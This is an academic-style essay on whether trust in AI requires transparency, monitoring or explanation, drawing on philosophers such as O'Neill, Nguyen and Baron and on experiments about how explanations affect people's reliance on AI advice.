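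These cases suggest that the argument is wrong to focus on exposure. The mother is willing to leave the matter to the sitter and the father is not, which explains their difference in trust better than how exposed each of them is. A more defensible claim is that monitoring is incompatible with trust when people monitor because they are unwilling to leave the matter to the other person.

Philosophers who think trust and monitoring are compatible can accept this version, since people check for many other reasons. A mother who glances at the baby monitor to see whether her son is asleep is not checking up on the sitter. On the three-place account of trust, she may also trust the sitter to keep him safe but not to get him to bed by eight, and so could check on his bedtime while still trusting the sitter with his safety. J. Adam Carter argues that trust also survives contingency planning, such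 as buying extra insurance for a teenager who borrows the car. The insurance limits what a crash would cost the parents but leaves the teenager as free as before. Leaving the sitter a neighbour's phone number seems equally compatible with trust.

Monitoring can also provide evidence for trust later. A parent might watch a new sitter for a few evenings and then put the camera away. How much the parent learns depends on whether the sitter knows about the camera. Suppose one sitter in ten is careless. A careful sitter's evening goes well 99% of the time. A careless sitter's goes well 50% of the time when she thinks no one is watching, but 95% of the time when she knows the camera is on. By Bayes' rule, after one good evening with a visible camera, the probability that the sitter is careless falls only from 10% to about 9.6%. With a hidden camera, it falls to about 5.3%. The hidden camera gives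 better evidence, but a sitter who finds it has good reason to stop trusting the parent.

None of this counts against transparency itself, which makes information available that people may or may not use for monitoring. If the father never opens the camera's app, the babysitter's work is still transparent to him, and he is still trusting her.

### Explanations and the unquestioning attitude

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) argues that two common demands on AI tools conflict. Policies often ask for AI systems that are explainable to their users and that those users trust. But an explanation improves decisions only if the user reflects on it and is ready to reject the system's advice, which the paper calls a deliberative attitude. Trust, in the sense the paper borrows from Nguyen, involves putting questions about the system's reliability out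 of mind, which a user cannot easily do while deliberating about its advice.

The paper's main example is Zoe, a clinician who uses an AI tool to help with prescriptions. If she helped to develop it and believes it suits her needs, she is more likely to stop questioning it, and may then no longer examine its explanations properly. The explanations could still help investigators trace a malfunction afterwards, but would do little to prevent one.

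This conflict is narrower than the one between trust and monitoring in general, because it arises only if trust is an unquestioning attitude. If Zoe's trust were just a belief that the tool is competent, she could study every explanation without contradiction. She might also avoid the conflict by questioning the tool for its first month and relying on it afterwards, or by questioning it only about children and rare diseases. The attitude Nguyen describes is a general disposition, so an occasional question need not end it. But the conflict is real if a hospital asks her to scrutinise every explanation and also wants her to stop thinking about whether the tool is reliable.

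The paper suggests giving deliberation and trust to different parties. For example, a pharmacist or regulator could examine the tool's reasons while Zoe continued prescribing. This could work well for faults that recur. If a fault affects 5% of prescriptions and a reviewer examines 60 at random, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of seeing at least one instance, though she still has to recognise it. But if only one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including it.

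Zoe also sees the patient in person. She may notice that he is confused about his medicines or looks much frailer than his records suggest, which a reviewer who sees only the records cannot. So the division of labour seems sound for judging the tool's general reliability, but Zoe still has to consider whether its advice suits this patient. Blame should be divided to match, because it would be unfair to tell Zoe to trust the tool and then hold her liable for every error she did not question. The paper suggests that a strong regulator could review such tools and limit clinicians' liability.

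### Secrecy, deception and public reasons

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill objected to a broader enthusiasm for transparency. She argued that deception damages trust, but secrecy often does not. A patient may trust his doctor without knowing anything about her other patients, and he would trust her less if she told him about them. Measures that reduce secrecy may therefore do little to increase trust unless they also reduce deception.

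O'Neill thought transparency could increase deception. People who know that their words will become public may be less truthful or say as little as possible. A manager who expects an employee to read his reference may write a pleasant one from which a new employer learns nothing useful. Disclosure can also produce more material than readers can sort, so that few people can tell which statements are true.

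Nguyen took up O'Neill's argument in *Transparency Is Surveillance* and reached a gloomier conclusion. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can fully appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons the public will accept, which is O'Neill's worry. But they may also sincerely limit themselves to actions they can defend to outsiders. The surgeon who found unexpected scar tissue might stick to her original plan if a lay committee had to approve every departure from it. Her patients would then lose some of the benefit of her skill, even though she had deceived nobody.

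Nguyen makes a similar argument about communities whose members share an understanding that is hard to explain to outsiders. He still thinks experts should be accountable, because openness exposes bias and corruption. He thinks people need both trust and transparency and have to accept a painful compromise between them.

The compromise may be easier to accept when the audience is smaller and better informed. A panel of surgeons could understand why their colleague changed her plan, and so would put less pressure on her to act only on reasons that anyone can follow. But the panel might protect its own members, and lay people would have to trust that it didn't.

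### Where the reasons matter morally

Unlike O'Neill, Warren von Eschenbach holds in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that trust requires transparency. This seems too strong as a claim about all trust, since patients trust surgeons whose reasons they could not follow, and Baier's traveller trusts strangers on a train while knowing nothing about them. The claim is more plausible for decisions whose fairness depends on how they were made.

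Suppose two programs score the risk of every prisoner in a state, and they agree on every score. One uses previous convictions, and the other uses a prisoner's old address, which in that state closely tracks race. The two are equally accurate and equally predictable. A prisoner with a high score has a much stronger complaint against the second program, but he cannot know this unless somebody can find out what the program uses. He would still have an interest in the reasons for his score even if it turned out to be right.

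The dispute over COMPAS also supports this, though less clearly. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants high-risk as white ones. Von Eschenbach notes that later researchers questioned ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias, but also raised other serious concerns that remain hidden because the system is not transparent. So critics could measure a disparity in the scores from outside, but secrecy made it harder to establish what caused it. Walmsley adds that judging a trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires knowing how much a characteristic such as race contributes to a decision.

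O'Neill could reply that the developer has deceived nobody by keeping its formula secret, and she may well be right. But a prisoner who has only the company's word cannot tell whether the secrecy hides deception, and he has more at stake than the company does. If trust depends on reducing deception, somebody has to be able to detect it, which usually requires access to some of what is secret. Her argument is therefore better as a case against indiscriminate publication than as a defence of COMPAS.

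Walmsley suggests making a system's decisions contestable when nobody can explain its inner workings. A person affected by a decision should have a way to challenge it, even if neither he nor the developer can say exactly how the system produced it. Some courts have not allowed defendants to question COMPAS as they could question a human witness. An appeal can correct a bad decision without anyone explaining how the program works, but someone who does not know what information the program used may struggle to say what was wrong with the decision. The right to challenge a score is therefore more useful to a prisoner who can also learn whether the program took his address into account.

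Von Eschenbach doubts that current technical methods for explaining neural networks will make them much clearer to most observers. If he is right about this and about the need for transparency, most people have no direct grounds for trusting an AI system. He proposes looking instead at the people, organisations and technology around the system, which together mediate trust in it. A prisoner could then have grounds to trust a risk-assessment program because he has grounds to trust those who run and oversee it.

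Publishing the program's workings would not remove this dependence on others. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), question the assumption that people who can see a system can understand and govern it. If the bank published its loan program's code, residents of the rejected district would have to trust that the bank ran this code on the data it described. Most would also need a programmer to read the code for them, and they would have to trust her to be competent enough to find a problem and honest enough to report it. If the bank paid her, they might be little better off than when the code was secret.

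## Whether trust requires an explanation

Even an honest and competent programmer might be unable to tell the residents why the program rejects them. Suppose it is a neural network with ten billion parameters, the numbers it has learned from data, and the bank gives her all of them. She would have complete access, but reading one parameter every second without sleeping would take her more than 300 years, and she still might not know why the program refused any particular loan. An applicant can also have an explanation without access. If the bank truthfully tells him that it refused him because he missed two payments in March, he knows why, even though the code is still secret.

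The applicant has to take the bank's word for its explanation. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out that transparency reveals how a system operates, whereas an explanation only represents it, so anyone who accepts an explanation has to trust the developer to have represented the system accurately. The applicant therefore needs to trust the bank somewhat before its explanation can increase his trust.

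*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that understanding a system's inner logic is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Many people nonetheless treat explanations as a condition of trust. The paper cites Google's advice on good practice, which calls interpretability crucial for trusting AI systems.

### Explanation and justification

Explaining an output means saying why the system produced it, while justifying it means saying why it is right, or at least acceptable. Suppose a program reports a melanoma in a photograph of a mole because the photograph includes a ruler, and in its training photographs doctors had mostly put rulers next to the moles that worried them. A biopsy then finds a melanoma. The ruler explains the program's report but is a poor reason to believe it, whereas the biopsy is an excellent reason even though it played no part in producing the report.

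Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, take a version of this distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. They imagine John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

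They argue that people affected by automated decisions need justifications more than explanations. Their model is the American appeals court, which examines the reasons a trial judge gave, not whether her years as a prosecutor actually determined her decision. Similarly, a patient whom a program has placed low in the queue for a kidney should hear good reasons for his place, such as how badly he and others need a transplant and how likely each is to survive it. In their view, people can trust a reliable model if its results are justifiable, even if nobody can explain them.

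Understanding is clearly not sufficient for trust. Babic and his co-authors imagine a program for allocating organs that is simple and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand the program, and understanding it would make them trust it less. Understanding also seems unnecessary for trust. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although pharmacologists still do not fully know how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and because they think the agencies that approve drugs want to protect patients.

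The comparison with appeals courts has a weakness, because a well-argued opinion would hardly justify upholding a verdict if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Similarly, good reasons for the same risk score would not satisfy the prisoner whose old address served as a proxy for his race. Babic and colleagues do allow a justification to appeal to the process as well as the results, and they mention a commitment to keeping race out of the calculation whatever the consequences. But nobody can honestly assure the prisoner that race played no part without knowing something about what affects his score. Justifying the process may therefore require much less than a full explanation, but it requires some of the same knowledge.

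### Baron's argument

The philosopher Sam Baron accepts that trust may sometimes require an explanation, but denies that this matters for AI. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues as follows:

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability.
2. Those kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI.
3. The kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require explainability.
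4. So explainability is not necessary for the trust in AI that matters.

The paper covers seven kinds of trust, which Baron divides into strong and moderate ones. He discussed several of them in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone. Strong trust involves expecting goodwill or a moral commitment. A woman who trusts a friend to look after her cat may expect him to feel obliged to do it, and Baron thinks she can tell whether her trust is reasonable only if she understands why her friend acts that way.

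Moderate trust does not require the other party to have a mind. One kind is Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. Another is giving something discretionary authority, or letting it decide in one's place, as people do when they give a lawyer power of attorney. Someone who gives a program this authority predicts that it will work and also thinks that it ought to, much as a driver does with a car under warranty. If the car breaks down, any moral complaint the driver has is against the manufacturer.

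Baron's claim about strong trust does not distinguish between understanding someone's motives or character and understanding why they did a particular thing. The cat's owner may need to know that her friend is fond of the cat or keeps his promises, but she does not need to know why he fed it tuna on Tuesday. Explaining why a system produced one output is more like explaining the tuna, so strong trust may not require that kind of explanation even between people. Baier's traveller, asleep on the train, seems to have no particular knowledge of the other passengers' motives either.

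These doubts do not weaken Baron's argument. If strong trust requires no explanation, his conclusion holds for strong trust too, and he no longer needs to show that such trust is inappropriate for AI. His first step is a concession to his opponents. But his list of kinds of trust must be complete, because an eighth kind that suited machines and required an explanation would refute his conclusion.

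Baron's argument depends mostly on his claim that moderate trust needs no explanation. He starts with reliance, which all these kinds of trust include. A hospital can compare a program's diagnoses with the diseases that patients turn out to have, and repeat the comparison in Australia, America and Europe, without examining how the program works. His interviewer asked whether somebody should at least be able to explain the program, as mechanics can explain a car. Baron replied by imagining that someone finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and over time its owner discovers that it is extremely good at matching his tastes. Baron thinks the owner can rely on the device even if nobody could, in principle, explain how it works.

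He says much the same about the unquestioning attitude. People adopt it towards most of their household technology without knowing how any of it works, and good evidence that something works well seems enough to make this reasonable. He also points out that people may stop questioning a system because constant questions get in the way. This practical reason is weaker support for his view, because a busy doctor would have it whether the program she used was good or bad. It can explain why she stops questioning the program, but it doesn't show that her trust is warranted.

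Recipes are also an easy case. The owner tastes each dinner the same evening, and a bad one does little harm. A bank that uses a program to refuse loans never learns which of the rejected applicants would have repaid. And an owner who has enjoyed 200 dinners may know nothing about what the device would recommend for a guest with a nut allergy. He needs better evidence than those dinners. An explanation of the device might help him find out whether it takes allergies into account, but he could also ask it for twenty recipes for such a guest and read the ingredients.

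Fairness is harder to judge from a record of results, because the two risk programs that agree on every prisoner would have identical records. An investigator could still find out which of them uses old addresses by inventing a prisoner, changing only his address, and seeing whether the score changes. *Trust in AI* goes further, arguing that interaction with a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust. Interaction does not seem sufficient, at least for warranted trust, because an investigator who never suspected addresses might never think to change one, and an explanation could have told her where to look. But Baron claims only that explanations are not necessary, and the address test supports that claim.

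### Fan's reply and Robertson's defence

In a short reply called *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), Ning Fan argued that people cannot appropriately trust opaque AI systems. Robertson sided with Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025). According to Robertson, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning past evidence from which they can properly infer how it will behave. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

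The dispute is largely about whether opacity prevents the evidence from being good enough to justify trust. If opacity ruled out appropriate trust regardless of the evidence, people could not appropriately trust paracetamol, whose workings are not fully understood. They might not be able to trust one another either, because neuroscientists do not fully understand how brains, which Baron compares to neural networks, process information. Although people, unlike paracetamol, can state their reasons, their stated reasons are not always the real ones, and they may not know the real ones themselves.

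A more plausible worry is that opacity makes it hard to know whether future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose a hospital program has predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, very well for three years. Unknown to anyone, its predictions are based partly on which blood tests the nurses order. Then the hospital introduces a new order form, the nurses order different tests, and the program starts to miss cases. Nothing in its record pointed to this danger, but an explanation of its predictions might have revealed it.

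This is a reason to test the program again whenever conditions change, but less clearly a reason never to trust it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes the related point that scientific conclusions are somewhat uncertain even when humans do all the work, because inductive reasoning can always go wrong. So anyone who takes Fan's side has to show that the risk with opaque systems is worse than the risks people already accept, and that risk varies a great deal between systems. A program that has done one narrow job for ten years in unchanging conditions may well be safer to rely on than a new drug, but one released last month for use in every kind of office probably is not.

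### Whether people can trust machines at all

Baron's remaining premise is that strong trust is inappropriate for AI. He thinks it quite implausible that current systems have the sophisticated mental life that goodwill or moral belief requires. He therefore recommends moderate trust, but other philosophers conclude that people cannot properly trust machines at all. Thomas Metzinger, a former member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's central idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, in his view, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

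Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument behind this complaint, which they find in Mark Ryan, Joshua Hatherley and others:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or meets moral obligations, towards the truster.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

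On this view, asking whether an AI system is trustworthy is a category error, because AI systems are not the kind of thing that can be either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Some who hold this view also worry that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to imagine that machines have human feelings.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Risk-assessment theories of trust, such as Gambetta's, don't require the trusted party to have motives or obligations. Machines therefore qualify easily, but, as Jones objected, these theories erase the distinction between trust and reliance. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude preserves it. Ryan and Hatherley could agree that people have this attitude to ropes and programs and still refuse to call it trust, in which case the disagreement would be partly about what the word means.

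Others argue that some machines could have the relevant features. Georg Starke and colleagues agree that a trustworthy thing must have intentions, but they define intentions broadly enough that some artificial systems might have them. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) argue that an AI system can have obligations that come from its function. A program for reading X-rays would then be obliged to find tumours. But by this standard an alarm clock would seem to be obliged to ring, and the woman who overslept still can't sensibly reproach the clock. Obligations of this kind may give "trustworthy" a meaning for machines, but not the same meaning it has when she looks for a trustworthy friend.

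Zanotti and his co-authors accept that difference. They treat trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core, and want "trustworthy AI" to express the ethical choices in a system's design and use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. One screening program misses 5 of them and wrongly flags 45 healthy people, while another misses 45 and wrongly flags 5. Each makes 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate, yet most patients would probably rather trust the first. Ryan could reply that the first is simply more reliable at finding cancer, and that any good values belong to the people who designed it. The example does show that the accuracy figure leaves out something patients care about, but it may not show that the missing thing is the program's trustworthiness.

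Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, organise the debate by defining trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Their survey suggests that the two sides sometimes disagree less than they seem to, because in several theories that permit trust in AI, the extra factor lies in people. On Philip Nickel's discretionary account, a user gives authority to the machine and has normative expectations of it, but its designers must answer for those expectations. Margit Sutrop holds that the trust is really in the designers and developers. Ryan could accept most of this without saying that he trusts a machine.

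A machine can also change how much people trust each other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of NarxCare, software widely used in the United States that scores how likely a patient is to misuse pain medication. A doctor who sees a high score may stop believing what the patient tells her about his pain. This can happen whether or not anyone can properly be said to trust the program itself.

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), Juri Viehoff approaches the dispute by asking what a concept of trust should do for us. He says it should distinguish trust from reliance, have explanatory strength, fit people's emotional reactions, and account for distrust. He argues that critics of trust in machines have neglected the last requirement. If only agents can be trusted, only agents can be distrusted, so people lose a way to object to machines.

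On Ryan's view, a woman who says she distrusts the face-recognition cameras at her station is making the same mistake as someone who says he trusts them. Giving up the idea of distrusting a machine may matter, because distrust is more than the absence of trust. A man neither trusts nor distrusts his doctor to repair his car, since car repairs have nothing to do with her. Durán and Pozzi, following Hawley, say that distrust includes a moral criticism. The woman could distrust the police who run the cameras, and she would be right to if they chose the system carelessly. But if everyone involved was careful and well-meaning, and the cameras still pick her out every week, she might not distrust any of these people. She could call the cameras inaccurate and harmful, and perhaps that is criticism enough, although it does not quite capture her refusal to leave the matter to them.

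In *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, Donati rejects both dismissing trust in autonomous systems completely and applying "genuine" trust to them. A position between the two seems right. People can clearly stop questioning a machine, and a word for this attitude is useful, but it does not entitle them to expect from the machine what they could expect from a friend.

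### If people can only rely on machines

A hospital that accepted Ryan and Hatherley's argument would choose its X-ray program in much the same way as before. It would still want to know how often the program is wrong and with which patients, because reliance, like trust, requires evidence of competence. But it would stop looking for evidence of goodwill in the program. A chatbot's statement that it cares about a patient gives her no reason to rely on it. The hospital would instead ask about the company's motives and commitments, such as whether the company earns more when the program recommends extra scans, whether it has promised to report faults, and who will pay if it doesn't report them.

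After a serious mistake, the program would need repairs, and the company or the hospital might owe the patient an apology or compensation. A "trustworthy AI" label could still be useful if buyers understood it as a claim about the product's tested performance and the conduct of the people responsible for it.

The demand for explanations would also partly move to those people. Baron agrees that strong trust is appropriate for the people who design, sell and use AI systems, and on his account it plausibly requires understanding why someone acts. If the hospital wants this kind of trust from its patients, it may have to tell them why it bought the program, how it tested it, and what its doctors do when they disagree with it, but it could do so without explaining any of the program's outputs.

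That is not always possible when officials adopt an output as their own decision. In September 2024 the Australian government published a policy that its use of AI should be transparent and explainable to the public. Baron considers a person who receives a large debt notice from Centrelink, the country's welfare agency. If the agency used a system it does not understand, it can only say that the AI worked out the debt. The official may have meant well, but the person still has no useful explanation of why he owes the money.

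### When an explanation contributes to trust

Something can support trust without being necessary for it, as a reference supports a job application. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, try to say when an explanation does this. They work with a version of the idea that trust excludes monitoring. In its full form, which they call paradigmatic trust, someone believes that a system is trustworthy and, because of that belief, relies on it with little or no monitoring. An explanation fosters such trust if and only if it meets two conditions:

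- It justifies the user's belief that the system is trustworthy.
- Through that belief, it causes the user to rely on the system with less monitoring.

Trusting a program is different from having good reason to think it useful, as Ferrario and Loi show with four kinds of doctor. One has used a program many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its workings with the engineers, so she has good reason to check it very little. A more cautious doctor also has good reason to think the program useful, but still looks for obvious errors that a skilled physician should catch. An enthusiast has stopped checking because his colleagues like the program or its screens are easy to use. A sceptic who started the job a few days ago has no view about the program and checks everything. Only the first doctor has the kind of trust that an explanation is supposed to foster.

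To see how an explanation might meet both conditions, suppose a hospital lets a doctor try out its sepsis program on past cases for three months. Each warning comes with a list of the readings that caused it. She finds that the correct warnings mostly cite falling blood pressure and rising lactate, both signs of sepsis, while most of the false ones come from a loose sensor. She concludes that the program will probably work on her own ward, except when a sensor is loose. Once the program is in use there, she acts on its warnings without repeating the analysis, unless a reading looks odd. If the lists are accurate, they give her good reason for her belief, and the belief is why she checks less. If the program had been responding to something irrelevant, she would probably have noticed and kept checking.

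Her colleague goes through the same trial and reaches the same conclusion. But he works nights with forty patients and has no time to check any warning, although he would like to check them all. He monitors the program as little as she does, and his belief in it is equally justified. The explanations still fail the second condition in his case, because his workload is the reason he doesn't check. Ferrario and Loi describe a similar physician, who has read good test results in a journal and wants to supervise the program but is not free to. They say he merely happens not to monitor it.

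They doubt that explanations given to users meet either condition. An explanation of why a program produced an output doesn't show how often its outputs are right. And a sensible doctor uses explanations to investigate suspicious outputs, which is a form of monitoring, so explanations should make her check more. Their first doubt seems too sweeping. A test at one hospital shows how often a program was right there, but knowing that the program responds to lactate and blood pressure rather than to the local order form is a reason to expect it to work at another hospital.

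Their doubt about monitoring is harder to answer. In the example, explanations let the doctor check less on the ward only because she had checked so much during the trial. A hospital that introduced the program without a trial could not expect explanations to reduce its doctors' checking right away, and perhaps should not want them to.

Ferrario and Loi think explanations do more for the public's trust in a doctor and program working together. Suppose the program alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. With the help of its explanations, the doctor corrects 30 of them and wrongly overrules 5 correct outputs, leaving 25 errors. The program is no more accurate than before, but the pair makes half as many errors as the program alone, so patients have better grounds for trusting the pair. This improvement depends on the doctor not trusting the program completely, and explanations can help by giving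 the doctor more reason to check its outputs.

### What else explanations are for

Explanations would be useful even if they contributed nothing to trust. Tom, the kidney patient, may suspect a mistake. Babic and his co-authors say that what really matters to people in his position is a right to a justification, and a justification would let him challenge the rules of the queue. But suppose a clerk has entered his age as 71 when he is 41. Even an impeccable moral case for the rules would not reveal the error. To find it, he has to know which facts about him the program used. He needs this much explanation even if he trusts the program entirely and distrusts only the clerk.

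A rejected applicant may also want to know what to change. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current methods often cannot guide people's actions. The method LIME illustrates both why this is so and where their argument may be too pessimistic. LIME builds a simple linear model that matches a complex one near a single case. Suppose a bank's program allows each applicant a debt of up to x²/100, where x is his income and both figures are in thousands of pounds. Steve earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, which is £1,000 over his limit. Near his income, every extra £1,000 he earns raises the limit by about £600, so a linear explanation would imply that he needs to earn about £1,700 more. This advice is quite good, since the true figure is about £1,600.

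Stacey earns £60,000 and owes £40,000, and the bank refuses her too. She would need to earn nearly £22,000 more according to Steve's line, but about £3,250 more would be enough. The line is wrong for her because a straight line can touch a curve at one point and be far from it elsewhere. Stacey needs an explanation made for her own case, and neither applicant should pass advice on to the other. Experiments would have to test how well such methods describe real systems, which are far more complicated.

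Explanations also help developers find faults. If developers learn that their program treats rulers as signs of melanoma, they can remove the rulers from its training photographs and test it again. Ferrario and Loi accept that this can lead to well-grounded trust, but only indirectly. Doctors who later use the improved program benefit from its greater reliability, whether or not they know about the explanation.

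Cheon argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that explanations support the warranted trust of people who receive decisions and strengthen the autonomy of those who make them. A judge who sees only that a prisoner's risk score is 8 out of 10 can follow the score or ignore it. If she learns that it counts a conviction that another court has since overturned, she can decide for herself how much weight the score deserves.

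Baron himself thinks there may be moral and political reasons to prefer systems that people understand. Citizens already put up with many inscrutable decisions by governments and large companies, and he suggests that this gets them into trouble. A society that refused to rely on anything it did not understand would be less efficient, but possibly healthier. This argument is about how people should live with powerful institutions, and it could succeed even if all their AI systems were demonstrably reliable.

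Consent also requires an explanation, though often not of how the program works. A patient whose doctors use AI to plan her radiotherapy should know what the treatment will do, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. She can probably consent without knowing how the network arrived at the plan, just as she can consent to taking paracetamol without knowing how it works. But if she is a singer, she may want to know whether the plan takes her voice into account.

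Sometimes whether to give a patient the output at all matters more than whether to explain it. Researchers at Stanford built a neural network that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within the next three to twelve months. A doctor could explain the prediction in as much detail as the patient liked, and the patient might still wish the doctor had first asked whether he wanted to hear it.

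## What explanations achieve in practice

Suppose a hospital's X-ray program starts outlining a patch of lung to explain each diagnosis, and the doctors say they trust it more. They may also be accepting its mistakes more readily, or the outlines may mark patches that had nothing to do with the diagnoses. An explanation therefore supports warranted trust only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong and is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the output.

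### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Experimenters can measure trust by asking people how much they trust a program, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. They can measure reliance by counting how often people take the program's advice, and appropriate reliance by checking whether people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

One of these measures can rise while another falls, as the invented figures below show. A doctor reads 100 X-rays with help from a program that reads 70 of them correctly. Each X-ray either shows a tumour or does not, so she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice.

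| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Right advice accepted (of 70) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | 10 | 22 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 70 | 88 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 74 |

With explanations, the doctor trusts and relies on the program more, but she makes 6 more mistakes. She gains 6 correct decisions by accepting more right advice and loses 12 by accepting more wrong advice. In general, if the program is right with probability p, her accuracy changes by p × ΔR − (1 − p) × ΔW, where ΔR and ΔW are the changes in how often she accepts right and wrong advice.

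The result depends heavily on p. If the program were right 95% of the time and her acceptance rates changed by the same amounts, she would make about six fewer mistakes in 100. But she would be no better at spotting the program's errors. Before, she accepted 86% of right advice and 33% of wrong advice. Now she accepts 94% of right advice and 73% of wrong advice, so her decisions depend much less on whether the advice is right. She would do better only because she defers more often to a good program, and the hospital could perhaps have achieved that by telling her how accurate the program is.

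### An experiment with used cars

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and gave them advice from an AI system. For 102 participants, the advice came with an explanation of how much the car's features had contributed to it, while the other 98 saw the advice alone. The system was 98% accurate in earlier tests, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong on half the cars. They did not tell participants during the experiment how well they were doing.

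The researchers counted how often advice changed a participant's mind. A switch was helpful if the participant gave up a wrong first judgement for right advice, and harmful if they gave up a right one for wrong advice. This measures the advice's influence better than counting how often people agreed with the system, since they may have agreed before they saw the advice. Over twelve decisions, participants averaged 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so on balance the advice made their decisions slightly less accurate.

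Participants who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches, but neither was reliably associated with more helpful ones. With both attitudes held constant, perceived transparency was associated with *fewer* harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.26). But its indirect association through the two attitudes was positive and larger (+0.43), so the total was +0.17. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations may work more as a persuasive cue than as a corrective.

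The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the coefficients make it look. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations. They measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire at the end, when people who had followed a lot of advice might have rated the system highly to justify doing so.

A direct comparison of the two groups avoids this problem. The paper's table of correlations implies that explanations raised perceived transparency by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale and trust by about 0.3. They added about 0.3 harmful switches and fewer than 0.1 helpful ones in twelve decisions. With 200 people, only the rise in perceived transparency is clearly larger than chance would produce. The experiment therefore shows that explanations made the system seem more transparent. It provides only weak evidence that they made decisions worse,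 and no sign of the improvement a hospital would hope for.

The setting was also unusual. The advice was right half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance, and little was at stake in judging the price of a car. Doctors treating patients with the help of a more accurate program might read explanations more carefully.

Matschak and colleagues recommend safeguards such as having users record their judgement before seeing an explanation, reminding them that the final decision is theirs, and asking them to justify any change of mind. The experiment did not test these safeguards. Its participants had already formed a first judgement and still abandoned a correct one in about one of every twelve decisions, so recording a judgement may not be enough by itself.

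### Earlier experiments and meta-analyses

In earlier experiments, too, trust and good decisions did not always go together. In 2016, René Kizilcec studied students whose marks an algorithm had adjusted. Those who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they also got a short explanation of how it worked. When he gave students still more detail, the gain in trust disappeared. He measured how much students trusted the grading, not whether they were right to trust it.

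Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked several thousand people to predict the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. So an explanation can make a system more predictable without making people better at catching its errors.

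In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged reviews or answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right, much like the doctor in the table.

Later meta-analyses mostly confirm what Bansal's group found. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. The two results are compatible because people can trust a system more without getting better at using it. Some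 kinds of explanation may still help, but their effects may not show up in averages over so many tasks.

### Disclosing the use of AI

Openness can also reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use at work affects trust in people such as professors, analysts and managers. In every experiment, participants trusted people who disclosed it less than those who said nothing. The effect remained when disclosure was compulsory, and Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a feeling that using AI in this way was not quite legitimate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

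Whether people were right to lower their trust depends on how the work was done. A translator who admits to using AI may have checked every line, in which case her client would be wrong to trust the translation less. But if she checked nothing, he trusted it too much before she told him. He can't know which from the disclosure alone, so he might do better to ask how she checked the translation. Honest people can also lose trust by disclosing, so anyone who expects this and doesn't expect to be found out has a reason to keep quiet.

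### Explanations from separate methods

An unfaithful explanation will mislead even a user who reads it carefully. The explanations about the cars came from SHAP, which changes a case's inputs, records how the output changes, and estimates how much each input contributed. The loan advice to Steve and Stacey used LIME. Saliency maps colour the parts of a picture that seem to have mattered most. All three methods give simplified, post hoc explanations. A full list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it.

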